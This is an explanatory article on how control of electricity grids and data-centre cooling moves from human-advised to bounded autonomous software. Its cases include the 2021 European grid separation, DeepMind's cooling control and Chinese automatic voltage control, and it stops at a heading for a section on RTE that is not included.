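# Staged Autonomy in Energy Systems: From Advice to Bounded Action, and What Stays Under Human Approval

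## How control of an energy system is divided between people and machines

Supply and demand on an electricity grid must match at every moment, and the current in each line and the voltage at each substation must stay within what the equipment tolerates. People and machines share this work. Some machines are simple devices that switch circuits automatically. Others are programs that advise control-room staff, and newer programs use machine learning to choose actions and sometimes carry them out. Companies often introduce such software in stages. It first observes, then recommends, and then acts alone within limits that people approved in advance. People still make the decisions where an error would spread widely or be hard to undo.

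### One overload, from milliseconds to hours

Whether people or machines can respond to a fault depends largely on how much time is available. On 8 January 2021 the grid of continental Europe, which normally runs at a single frequency of 50 hertz, split in two. The trouble began at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, in a busbar coupler, which is a switch that joins two busbars (the junctions where a substation's lines and transformers meet). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators (the companies that run the high-voltage grids), set up an expert panel to investigate. The panel's main report, ENTSO-E (2021), describes the current through that switch almost second by second.

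Between noon and one o'clock the current hovered around 1,536 amperes, 80% of the coupler's permanent limit, and set off more than 50 alarms at HOPS, the Croatian operator. The dispatchers checked the forecast, expected no significant change and kept monitoring the current. Just before 14:01 it passed the permanent limit of 1,920 amperes. Regional staff rang the national control centre, and together they chose a remedy, which was to move one line to the other busbar to relieve the coupler. They were still assessing it at 14:04:26, when a protection relay opened the coupler's circuit breaker. Engineers had set the relay to do this automatically after five seconds above 2,080 amperes. The dispatchers' screen refreshed only every ten seconds, so they never saw the last rise. The panel thought a faster screen would have made little difference, because nobody could have reacted in the time left.

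The power then shifted to other paths, adding to their load. Two transformers tripped within about two seconds, and a Serbian line tripped about twenty seconds later. Relays disconnected one line after another between Romania and the Adriatic, in one recorded case opening the breaker within 60 milliseconds. The split was complete 43 seconds after the coupler opened, according to the timeline in ENTSO-E's *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), an early account of the event.

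Frequency control responded within seconds. The north-western part of the grid had lost 5,800 megawatts of supply and its frequency fell to 49.74 hertz, according to ENTSO-E's summary of the panel's findings, *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021). Power stations raised their output automatically. Industrial customers in France and Italy were also disconnected automatically, as agreed in their contracts, which cut demand by about 1,700 megawatts. If such measures are not enough, under-frequency relays cut off ordinary customers as the last automatic resort. By 14:09, when five of the large operators held their first telephone conference, the frequency was back within about 0.1 hertz of normal.

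On a timescale of minutes, a program called automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations to maintain the grid's frequency and its agreed power exchanges with neighbouring grids. The program quite commonly suspends itself when a measurement fails, and staff then dispatch the power stations by hand, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy. In the study's examples, the time staff have to correct a violated limit ranges from zero to thirty minutes, with five minutes for a severe frequency deviation and thirty for some voltage limits.

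People took about an hour to reconnect Europe's grid. Under European rules, the Romanian operator should have led the south-eastern area, but it had a major disturbance in its own grid, so the Serbian operator led instead. Operators must make some decisions before a problem appears. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at the French transmission operator RTE, points out that switching a line is quick but starting a power station can take hours, so an operator who waits for the problem to appear may be too late to start one.

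### Inside the control room

Operators monitor the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements from substations and carries commands back to switches. An energy management system builds on SCADA with programs that analyze the grid. One, the state estimator, works out a consistent picture of the whole grid from measurements that are incomplete and partly wrong. Another, contingency analysis, uses that picture to calculate what would happen if a line or generator failed.

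The calculation supports the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Where a loss would break a limit, operators can change the grid beforehand, or they can prepare a remedy and apply it only if the loss occurs. The second option relies on equipment that can tolerate a brief overload. Cassiadoro and colleagues report that each transmission operator in North America must assess its system at least every 30 minutes.

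An N-1 check covers only the failures on its list. The Croatian dispatchers ran one that afternoon, choosing the loss of the Serbian line as the worst case, and found no violation. Their automatic calculation could not test the loss of the coupler because the grid model treated the two busbars as a single point, and a manual calculation would have taken too long once the alarm came. Advisory software using the same model would have missed the danger too. Slow human judgement is therefore only partly to blame for the event, although three and a half minutes of telephone calls did not help.

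Authority in a control room follows a hierarchy. At HOPS, operators in remote control centres acknowledge alarms and report them to regional dispatchers, who report to the national centre. Operators at different companies may take much the same actions: change how lines connect, change what power stations produce, or reduce demand. Marot and colleagues describe French operators working out remedies largely by hand and from experience, then testing them in a simulator before acting. For planned work, staff follow a switching order, a written sequence that names each device, the position it must take and the checks between steps. Opening a switch in the wrong order can destroy equipment, and energising a line too early can kill the crew working on it.

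The same paper, a 2020 design proposal, argues that operators must remain responsible for a critical system because only people can at present coordinate, explain and answer for decisions of this kind. It does not test this experimentally. The claim that only people can answer for decisions is more durable, because it rests on law and organisation, while the claim that only people can explain them could weaken as software improves.

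### One tap change at every stage

A tap changer adjusts the ratio between a transformer's windings in small steps, each of which typically changes the voltage on one side by around 1%. Suppose solar panels have pushed up the voltage in a town on a bright afternoon, and lowering the tap by one step would correct it. The table shows how that step would be handled at each stage as software gains authority.

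| Stage | What the program does | Who decides | Who moves the tap | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Displays the voltage and tap position | Operator | Operator, by remote control | Measurements and the operator's command |
| Shadow mode | Computes a tap change on live data but sends nothing | Operator, without using the result | Operator | The computed change beside what the operator did |
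| Advisory operation | Recommends one step down | Operator | Operator | The recommendation, the operator's response and the resulting voltage |
| Approval operation | Prepares the command and waits | Operator, by accepting or refusing | Program, after acceptance | The command, who accepted it and when, and the result |
| Bounded autonomous action | Lowers the tap without asking | Program, within limits people approved | Program | The trigger, the command, the limits in force and any handover to people |

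Shadow mode is safe because the program controls nothing, but this also limits what people can learn from it. The program's tap changes are never carried out, so no one sees how the grid would have responded to an afternoon of them. When the program and the operator choose differently, no one can tell from the mismatch alone which choice was better. Cassiadoro and colleagues propose a similar stage, in which a machine-learning tool would run in parallel with conventional contingency analysis to check the tool's accuracy. They add that new tools of any kind can take many years to move from testing to use by operators.

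Under advisory operation, the operator has to find the transformer and enter the command, which gives them one more chance to notice that the program has picked the wrong one. Approval operation replaces these steps with a click. Marot and colleagues worry that staff who rely on persuasive recommendations may lose the expertise they need when the program fails.

Bounded autonomous action is a closed loop in which the program changes the equipment and then reacts to the measured result. At this stage, people approve an operating envelope, the limits within which the program may act. For the tap changer, the envelope might restrict the program to this one transformer, one step at a time and a handful of steps per hour, and require fresh measurements and a voltage within a stated band. The envelope has to shrink when conditions worsen. Cassiadoro and colleagues similarly describe the limits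 on human operators as a space whose volume changes in real time with unforeseen events.

A fallback takes over outside the envelope. Here it could be an operator or the ordinary voltage regulator fitted to many transformers, which moves the tap whenever the voltage has stayed outside a fixed band for a set time. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI systems that run operations, calls for a graded fallback designed in advance. A breached threshold would narrow what the system may do, a persistent breach would return it to a conservative rule, and a sustained high-risk state would require a person's authorisation before anything further happens. The paper also calls for logging the state, trigger, action and reason each time. It reports no field trial of the scheme.

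Formal autonomy scales divide the range differently and usually grade whole systems. Here, a stage describes a single action, because one program can operate at several stages at once. For example, it might adjust transformer taps without approval, require approval before switching a line, and only give advice on disconnecting customers.

### What makes an action high-consequence

An action is high-consequence if an error in it could affect many customers, damage equipment, endanger people or be hard to reverse. A wrong tap change on a transformer normally affects only the customers it supplies. But the opening of a single switch, the coupler at the Ernestinovo substation, split the continent's grid, because that afternoon it was carrying power that the neighbouring lines could not absorb. How far an error spreads therefore depends on the state of the grid as much as on the device. Even tap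 changers can do harm when a grid is close to voltage collapse, because restoring customers' voltage also restores demand that the grid can no longer supply.

Reversibility is just as easy to misjudge. The coupler could mechanically close again at any time. But once the two halves of Europe ran at different frequencies, closing it safely required bringing those frequencies together, agreeing on the points of reconnection, and having a device confirm that the two sides matched. The relays had acted over five seconds, and their effects were not undone until 15:08.

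The division of control also depends on how much time a person has to intervene. According to ENTSO-E, the protection on the Serbian line let it run for 20 minutes above 1,920 amperes, so that an operator could reduce the current, but for only 20 seconds above 2,300 amperes, to prevent equipment damage. Requiring human approval makes sense in the first case, but 20 seconds is too short for approval to be more than a formality.

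These considerations can conflict. Human approval is more important when an error would spread widely and be hard to undo, but it is impossible when action is needed within seconds. Both conditions applied to the relays that split Europe's grid. According to the panel's report, nothing may come between a protection device and its breaker, and the line-by-line trips saved the system from more serious damage. The panel asked for earlier human action instead of a veto over the relays. It wanted alarm levels that leave operators enough time to act and a predefined remedy for each level.

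### Fixed automation and learned systems

The coupler's relay follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence. A technician can feed it a test current, watch it trip and know how it will behave in service. This test shows what the relay will do, but not whether tripping will be good for the grid. At Ernestinovo, the relay worked correctly, with a logged delay of 4.999 seconds against a setting of five, and its trip started the cascade.

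A learned system's behaviour comes from its training data, which consist mostly of ordinary days. Cassiadoro and colleagues list four obstacles to using machine learning in control rooms in 2021: few realistic records of rare events, a grid whose layout keeps changing, methods that nobody had verified at full scale or under adverse conditions, and operators' distrust. They concluded that such tools could assist the existing real-time applications but not replace them. Their assessment predates the present generation of language models, and later deployments are a better guide to what is possible. Rare events remain difficult because a grid produces few of them, however good the model is.

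Dai and colleagues argue that language models generate plausible continuations of text, whereas a grid command must satisfy physical limits every time, and an instruction in a prompt does not enforce those limits. They propose that the learned component suggest commands and that a separate, explicit check certify or correct each one. Engineers can test this check much as they test a relay. The check reduces uncertainty but does not remove it, because it covers only the limits written into it, and a series of commands may do harm even if each one passes.

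An arrangement for dividing control, whether it uses an old relay or a new model, can be described by what the machine may do, what limits it, who approves its actions, and how control returns to people. At Ernestinovo, the weak point was approval. Engineers had approved the relay's action in advance for every future occasion, and had derived its threshold from the rating of a measuring transformer, the most limiting piece of equipment at the coupler. The setting protected the transformer well. The panel recommended that operators include such settings in the security limits they work to, and share them with neighbouring operators where a trip could have effects across a border.

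## Data-centre cooling: from recommendations to direct control

Nearly all the electricity that servers use ends up as heat, and a data centre removes it with pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines). Staff set target values, called setpoints, for things such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, and ordinary controllers adjust valves and motors to reach them. The best combination of setpoints changes with the weather and the load. Between 2016 and 2018, Google and DeepMind, an AI laboratory in the same corporate group, moved software for choosing setpoints from advising staff to acting autonomously within limits.

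*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version of the system. A group of neural networks, trained on records from thousands of sensors, predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to test whether a recommended action would break an operating limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and made the changes themselves.

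Google changed this arrangement because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, according to Gamble and Gao (2018) in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The operators had learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but they asked whether they could have similar savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao mention no intermediate stage in which operators approved the system's actions. The new program ran every five minutes, so such a stage could have required 288 approvals a day at each site, and few people would have reviewed that many requests carefully.

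### One five-minute cycle

In each cycle, a program in Google's cloud receives a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards low-confidence actions and any that would break safety limits written by the data centre's operators. It then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre. The local control system checks the instruction against its own limits before adjusting the equipment, and the next snapshot records the result.

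Gamble and Gao do not explain how the program measures confidence, but *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar algorithm in full. It uses ten networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The algorithm allows an action only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average prediction, σ the standard deviation across the networks, u the limit, and α a caution setting, here 1. For example, if the limit is 45°F and the networks predict a water temperature of 44.6°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6°F, the algorithm rejects the action because the sum, 45.2°F, is over the limit. This check detects uncertainty only when the networks' predictions differ, so it can miss errors that all ten share because they were trained on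 the same records.

The local check does not depend on those predictions, so it can stop a bad instruction that a fault in the cloud program has let through. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards in all:

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes low-confidence actions before the program chooses |
| Two-layer verification | Checks the action against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against local limits on site |
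| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when it leaves AI control |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time and takes precedence over the program |

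When Google gave the program direct control, it also limited the program to a narrower operating range. The company accepted smaller savings as a result and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

### What the savings figures measure

Evans and Gao reported that the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Their example is a day at one live data centre, with the recommendations switched on and then off. They said this equalled a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. For a site with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower it to about 1.10. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still cited these figures in January 2026, but described them as results for Google's whole fleet and the 15% as an improvement in PUE itself. A 15% cut in PUE itself would take the same site to 0.95, which is impossible because a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside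 it.

The 2018 figures use another measure, the power needed to deliver a given amount of cooling. This improved by 12% over the historical baseline before AI control when direct control launched, and by around 30% nine months later. The lower figure in the second announcement does not show that direct control saved less, because the first figure covers total cooling energy in an on-off test, while the second is a trailing twelve-month result compared with past performance, under tighter limits. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to the growing amount of training data. Weather, server load and equipment changes could explain part of it, and the post reports no alternating periods of ordinary control that would separate these effects.

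Both sets of numbers come from company blog posts. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics have faulted the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google, published a better-controlled test in 2022. They worked with Trane, which provides building-management systems, and used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from results which actions bring the most reward (here, the lowest energy use). The test sites were a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings and a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

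Each trial lasted three months. The learned program and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. The program used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules beforehand, so the gain over a typical plant might be larger. The savings shrank on hot days and under heavy load, when the machines run close to capacity and the program has fewer options.

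The program could adjust twelve settings, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. It worked under 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the plant's measured condition. Software can always enforce a limit on commands by refusing to send any command that would break it. Meeting a limit on the plant's condition, such as keeping a water temperature below 45°F, depends on a forecast. The program sometimes broke some of these limits, about as often as the ordinary controller did.

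Writing the limits down proved difficult. Facility managers can recognize a problem when they see one, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance as inequalities. Some limits contradicted each other, and in some cycles no permitted action remained. Others were so tight that Trane's old controller broke them. The engineers found several of these when they noticed the old controller taking actions that the new program was not allowed to take, and they relaxed those limits. Google's two-layer check also depends on written limits.

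The historical data caused a different problem: Trane's rules had chosen the same settings so consistently that the networks learned to predict energy use from weather and load alone. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this, so the team wrote tests that changed one setting at a time and checked whether the prediction changed as engineers expected. It also trained the networks only on data from days when the program was in control, although there was about ten times as much from the old controller. To vary those data, the program used 5% of its cycles to try actions that looked promising but uncertain, which it could not have done in shadow mode.

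Sensors drifted as well. In one case a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer, and the program learned to request 47°F to deliver 45°F, the permitted maximum. This saved energy, but such a correction could become an error once a technician recalibrates the sensor.

A fixed rule set how many chillers ran. Each chiller was supposed to start or stop no more than once every two hours, and the networks predicted only fifteen minutes ahead. The order in which chillers start changes only every few weeks, so the team left it entirely outside the program's control.

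Trane's rules controlled each plant by default, and the program could control the equipment only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the program broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. The researchers or Trane could also stop the program by hand, after which Trane had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

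*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to Google's. Google's program had the same authority over the equipment whether or not it counts as reinforcement learning.

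### Learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has given machine-learning programs control of cooling equipment inside the server room. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports trials during 2024 at a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. The program set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air towards the servers. It learned from 15 to 20 months of existing records for each room, without experimenting on live equipment during training.

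The researchers first inspected the program's output in open loop, without letting it act. The data centre's operator then allowed it to control four units in each of two rooms, while conventional controllers ran the rest. Once that had worked, the program took over six units and finally all ten or eleven. The operator here expanded the program's control by giving it more units, so at first most of each room's cooling did not depend on it.

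Over more than 2,000 hours of operation, the energy the cooling units used relative to the servers' energy use fell by 14% to 21%. The researchers observed no breach of the 25°C limit in the aisles that supply cold air. However, the 21% figure comes from comparing a single day in November with conventional control in early May. A separate before-and-after test in November also found a clear drop, so the season is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. The percentages cover only the units in the room, not the chillers, although upstream pump speeds and water temperatures stayed stable when the program took over.

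Zhan and colleagues describe a more direct control path than Google's. Every five minutes, their program wrote commands straight to the cooling units, averaging each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes. The temperature limit entered through training, where hotter air lowered the program's reward, which discouraged breaches but did not block them. On a small test rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C, two other learning methods used less energy but let the air get too warm. The researchers' own method stayed within the limit there too, but its good record in production is little evidence of what would have stopped a bad command.

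Commercial products are spreading faster than published evidence of this kind. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of data-centre vendors said they offered AI features, most often for cooling optimisation and energy management. These features may give advice without directly controlling equipment. The research review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

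Many operators remain reluctant to give software control. In an Uptime survey of more than 600 operators, reported by IEEE Spectrum, about one in three would trust AI to control equipment and only 14% would trust it to change equipment configurations. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that trust was still highest for lower-risk uses such as analysing sensor data, and that expectations of AI's benefits had slipped slightly. Eight years after Google's announcement, direct control by learned software is available but is not normal practice across the industry.

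Automated control of liquid cooling, which carries heat away from densely packed servers, is at an earlier stage. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for this task, sets out a plan to test controllers on a small physical rig, then run them in shadow mode in a real data centre, and only then allow them limited, supervised control of non-critical equipment.

### Why cooling suits direct control

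Heat builds up more slowly than an electrical fault. The programs at Google, in the Trane trials and in China all acted every five minutes, which leaves time for a second check and often for a person to step in. The relay at the Ernestinovo substation allowed only five seconds. The five-minute cycle also produces about 300 measured results a day, so engineers can find out within weeks whether a program saves energy, whereas a grid operator may wait years for a particular kind of emergency.

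Ownership is also simpler in data centres than on a power grid. Google owned the data centres, employed the operators who wrote the limits, and would have borne most of the cost of overheated servers. The other trials involved several companies, but one site operator could grant or withdraw control without consulting neighbouring operators. On a grid, by contrast, a switching action can shift power onto lines that belong to another company or another country.

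Most cooling settings are easy to reverse. If a new water temperature works badly, the program or an operator can restore the old value in the next cycle. But frequent starts wear out chillers, and restoring a setting does not repair a server that has already overheated. The time available to react when cooling fails also depends on the building, because racks that produce more heat overheat sooner. Donnellan and colleagues found that 24% of data-centre operators now have some server racks drawing 30 kilowatts or more, up from 19% a year earlier.

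The fallback was in working order because it was the system that had run the plant before. In the Trane trials it ran the plant every other day, so staff had fresh evidence that both it and the handover worked. Operators who leave a learned program in charge for years will not get that evidence unless they schedule time under the old rules. They will also have to update those rules as the equipment changes.

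## Voltage control on the transmission grid

Staff on a transmission grid, like those in a cooling plant, control much of their equipment through setpoints. In parts of China, software has been changing some voltage setpoints since the 2000s without staff approving each change. Every substation has an upper and a lower voltage limit. Voltage that is too high strains equipment insulation. If it is too low, lines must carry more current to deliver the same power, which wastes energy and can lead to voltage collapse on a badly stressed grid.

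### What moves the voltage

Voltage on a transmission grid depends mainly on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields but does no useful work. In *Review of Challenges and Research Opportunities for Voltage Control in Smart Grids*, Sun, Guo and colleagues approximate the voltage drop along a line as (PR + QX)/V, where P is active power, Q reactive power, R the line's resistance, X its reactance and V the voltage at the receiving end. On high-voltage lines R is small compared with X, so the drop is close to QX/V.

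Operators can change reactive power by giving a generator a new voltage setpoint, which its regulator holds by adjusting the rotor current. They can also switch capacitor banks, which supply reactive power in fixed blocks, switch reactors, which absorb it, or change transformer taps.

Demand changes all day, so the grid needs many routine voltage corrections. Each typically moves the voltage by around 1% or less, disconnects no customers and can be undone by the opposite action. The main drawback of frequent switching is wear on switches and tap changers. A capacitor bank must also discharge before reconnection.

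Some voltage problems develop too fast for a control centre to respond to. According to the same review, the voltage can climb sharply within two to three seconds when wind farms trip one after another. After a fault, stalled air conditioners can draw more than 12 times their usual reactive power. Local regulators and protection must handle these events, but a central program can help beforehand by keeping reactive power in reserve.

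### Closed-loop control in China

Chinese dispatchers used to correct voltages by telephoning the plant or substation that could help, according to Tsinghua University's profile of the team that automated the work. France had introduced system-wide automatic voltage control (AVC) in the 1980s, but its fixed design did not suit a grid growing as fast as China's. Hongbin Sun and his colleagues at Tsinghua therefore designed a version that redraws its control zones as the grid changes.

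*An Adaptive Zone-Division-Based Automatic Voltage Control System With Applications in China* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2013) describes three levels of control. The top level calculates economical voltages for the whole grid and sets targets for representative substations. The middle level chooses generator setpoints to meet those targets, and each generator's own regulator forms the bottom level. The upper two levels run as software in one control centre.

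The middle level can include a limit on step size. *New Approach to Voltage/Reactive Power Management for PJM System* (Tong, 2010), a presentation on using automatic voltage control (AVC) in the United States, gives the rule as C·ΔQ ≤ ΔVmax, where ΔQ is the change in a plant's reactive output, C is the change in the plant's voltage per unit of ΔQ, and ΔVmax is the largest voltage step allowed. If each megavar (the unit of reactive power) changes the voltage by 0.02 kilovolts (kV) and the limit is 1 kV, the program can change the plant's output by at most 50 megavars at a time.

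Jiangsu province tested the system from 2001 and accepted it for live operation in 2004, according to *智慧電網與自動電壓控制技術* (石, 2011), a Taiwan Power Company report on a visit to the developers. Measurement errors were a particular danger in closed loop because a program relying on a faulty reading could push a substation past its limit while the screen showed a safe value. The team added protective measures, then worked in shifts to watch the commands and their effects during the first closed-loop run. Guo Qinglai, then a doctoral student, stayed in the computer room for 72 hours. Neither account mentions a standard the program had to meet before it could send commands, such as a number of days without error.

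The program first switches capacitors and reactors to make a coarse correction, then uses generators to fine-tune the voltage. This leaves the generators' faster response available for emergencies. If the optimization fails to find a solution, the program uses earlier data, which become less reliable the longer the failure lasts.

North China's regional grid began closed-loop voltage control in 2007. By the end of 2010 it covered 35 generators, with about 54% of the capacity that the regional centre dispatched directly. According to a later Tsinghua profile, the system provides closed-loop control of 81% of China's hydro and thermal plants and 88% of its substations above 220 kV, and saves Jiangsu nearly 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. Sun and colleagues evaluated the system in the field by comparing similar days. This is better evidence than a simulation, but differences between the chosen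 days could have affected the results.

Equipment wear became a practical problem. *地区电网AVC系统应用分析*, a study of AVC in the Jinshan district, lists transformers and capacitors that exceeded their permitted number of operations, and devices that twice failed to carry out a command. For a higher-voltage project, *淮沪特高压工程自动电压控制系统(AVC)无功电压控制策略研究* proposes a planned switching pattern, supplemented by automatic corrections. One of its stated aims is to switch capacitors and reactors as rarely as possible.

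In 2007 the Tsinghua group also developed a preventive-control system for threats to the grid's stability, but that system advised dispatchers and did not act automatically.

### The trial at PJM

PJM coordinates the grid across 13 US states and Washington, DC. In 2010 the companies that owned the lines set the voltage schedules for their own areas, and PJM supplied a default where an owner had none. Tong, a strategist at PJM, argued that this left the wider system uncoordinated. PJM planned to study automatic voltage control (AVC), then evaluate it online on a test system before putting it into production.

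*Study of system-wide Automatic Voltage Control on PJM system* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2010) describes the study's first simulations, which used eight snapshots of the grid. Tong also presented results for 24 hourly snapshots from 26 June 2010, in which the proposed settings cut calculated losses by an average of 1.29%. His hourly counts show that voltage violations fell by about a fifth over the day but rose in four consecutive snapshots between nine o'clock and noon. An operator deciding whether to allow closed-loop control would need to understand what happened in those hours, even though the daily total improved.

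The program ran alongside PJM's existing system for nine months from January 2010, according to *Voltage control practices and tools used for system voltage control of PJM* (Tong, Souder and colleagues, 2011). It used live data to calculate schedules for generators, tap changers, and switchable capacitors and reactors. The program ran in shadow mode, and the reported saving of more than $17 million a year was a calculated potential benefit.

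PJM also wanted settings that would still work after equipment failures. *Optimal Voltage Control of PJM Smart Transmission Grid* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2013) describes how the program searched for the failures that would cause the worst voltage violations, tightened its limits and optimized again. The developers used third-party software to check results from four months of online operation. Tsinghua's profile also reports a six-month online test and an information-security review by the US energy regulator that lasted three years and four months.

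Later descriptions do not make clear what the program was allowed to do. Sun's biography in *Energy Circuit-based Integrated Energy Management System* (2022) says the system "has been applied to" more than 100 Chinese control centres and PJM's, which could mean a test, advice or direct control. The published accounts of the trial do not describe the program sending commands to equipment, or operators carrying out its schedules, so they support only the claim that it ran in shadow mode. Closed-loop control would also have meant adjusting equipment owned by PJM's member companies, which numbered more than 400.

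### Grid Mind in Jiangsu

The Tsinghua program calculates settings from a model of the grid each time it runs. Grid Mind, from the research institute GEIRI North America, uses a neural network trained to choose settings directly from measurements. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) presents the system as an assistant to operators in the medium term and the core of a robot operator in the long term. In this design, the agent suggests an action and predicts its result, and a supervisor verifies the suggestion before it takes effect.

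The same team installed a later agent in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in November 2019 (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*). The agent covered the high-voltage grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, around 100 lines and 12 generators at five power plants.

Every five minutes the agent received the voltages, their phase angles (the relative timing of the voltage waves) and the active and reactive power on the lines. It responded in under 20 milliseconds with a voltage setpoint for each plant, between 0.9 and 1.1 times the nominal value. During training, it earned a reward that depended on the calculated result:

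- If a line or voltage was still outside its limits, the reward was −(line overload)/10 − (voltage violation)/100, with both terms growing as the breach grew.
- If everything was within limits and losses fell, it was 50 − 1000ΔP, where ΔP is the change in losses.
- If losses rose by 2% or more, it was −100.
- Otherwise, it was −1 − 50ΔP.

If ΔP is a fraction, a 3% cut in losses earns 80 points. The formula does not penalize large or frequent setpoint changes, so a separate check would have to limit their size and frequency.

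Diao and colleagues used 7,249 grid snapshots from 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020. The agent produced valid settings for 99.41% of them and cut losses by an average of 3.6%. Of the 1,019 snapshots with voltage violations, it fully corrected 1,014 and reduced the violations in the other five. A power-flow program produced these results by calculating how the real grid would have responded. The team also shuffled additional copies of the snapshots before splitting them into training and test sets, so the agent had probably seen much of the test data during training.

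*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, provides a baseline using 10,433 Jiangsu snapshots from January to March 2020. A program that chose setpoints at random solved all but 1.4% of them when allowed up to 1,000 tries, and needed about 12 on average. The trained agent, limited to one try with its preferred action, failed on 2.2% of the test snapshots. Most of these problems evidently had many acceptable answers, which makes the high success rates less impressive. Neither paper compares the agent with Jiangsu's existing AVC system, and the agent's 20-millisecond response is of limited value if it acts only every five minutes.

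Grid Mind, the agent described in *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations* (2020), does not appear to have operated real equipment in the reported tests. Diao and colleagues describe the tests as numerical simulations in a real-time environment, and they do not report operators acting on the agent's suggestions. They mention a separate pilot, then under way, that would use learned commands to switch capacitors and reactors in closed loop in a small zone. A simulated grid can also close the loop, so the abstract's description of Grid Mind as a "closed-loop control agent" does not show that it controlled real equipment.

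There appear to be no published results from that pilot, and no public report from 2025 or 2026 of a learned agent controlling transmission voltage in closed loop. Di Shi, one of Grid Mind's developers, still called real-world use "underexplored" in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written with engineers at the grid operator ISO New England. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers designed with grid operators, finds that existing reinforcement-learning methods still have trouble staying within the grid's physical limits.

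### One high voltage and three possible actions

As an illustration, suppose a 220 kV substation has the same relative limits as the grid in Zhangjiagang, 0.97 to 1.07 times nominal, or 213.4 to 235.4 kV. Demand falls late in the evening and the voltage rises to 236.5 kV. The program may act alone only if it predicts that one action will bring the voltage down to 235.0 kV or less, which leaves a small margin for measurement error.

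| Possible action | Predicted voltage | Limit on autonomous action | Current situation | May the program act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a plant's setpoint by 3 kV | 234.7 kV | At most 1 kV every five minutes | The step is too large | No |
| Disconnect a 40-megavar capacitor bank | 234.8 kV | At most four switchings a day, 30 minutes apart | Two today, the last three hours ago | Yes |
| Move a transformer tap by one step | 234.1 kV | At most ten steps a day | Ten steps already today | No |

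The predicted voltage drop from switching off the capacitor bank is QX/V. With a reactance of 10 ohms between the substation and the rest of the grid, removing 40 megavars lowers the voltage by 40 × 10 / 236.5, or about 1.7 kV. A permitted 1 kV change at the power plant would lower the substation's voltage by only 0.6 kV, leaving it above its limit.

Before disconnecting the bank, the program runs an N-1 check on the voltages that would result. It then sends the command and measures the result. The bank must stay disconnected for at least 30 minutes, so the program cannot keep switching it on and off as demand fluctuates. If the switch twice fails to respond, the program stops using it and alerts an operator.

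If the bank had also reached its daily limit, the program could not correct the voltage alone, because the 1 kV change at the plant would not be enough. It would have to ask an operator to approve an eleventh tap change, and the operator would decide whether correcting the voltage sooner was worth the extra wear.

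## Congestion control at RTE, the French transmission operator

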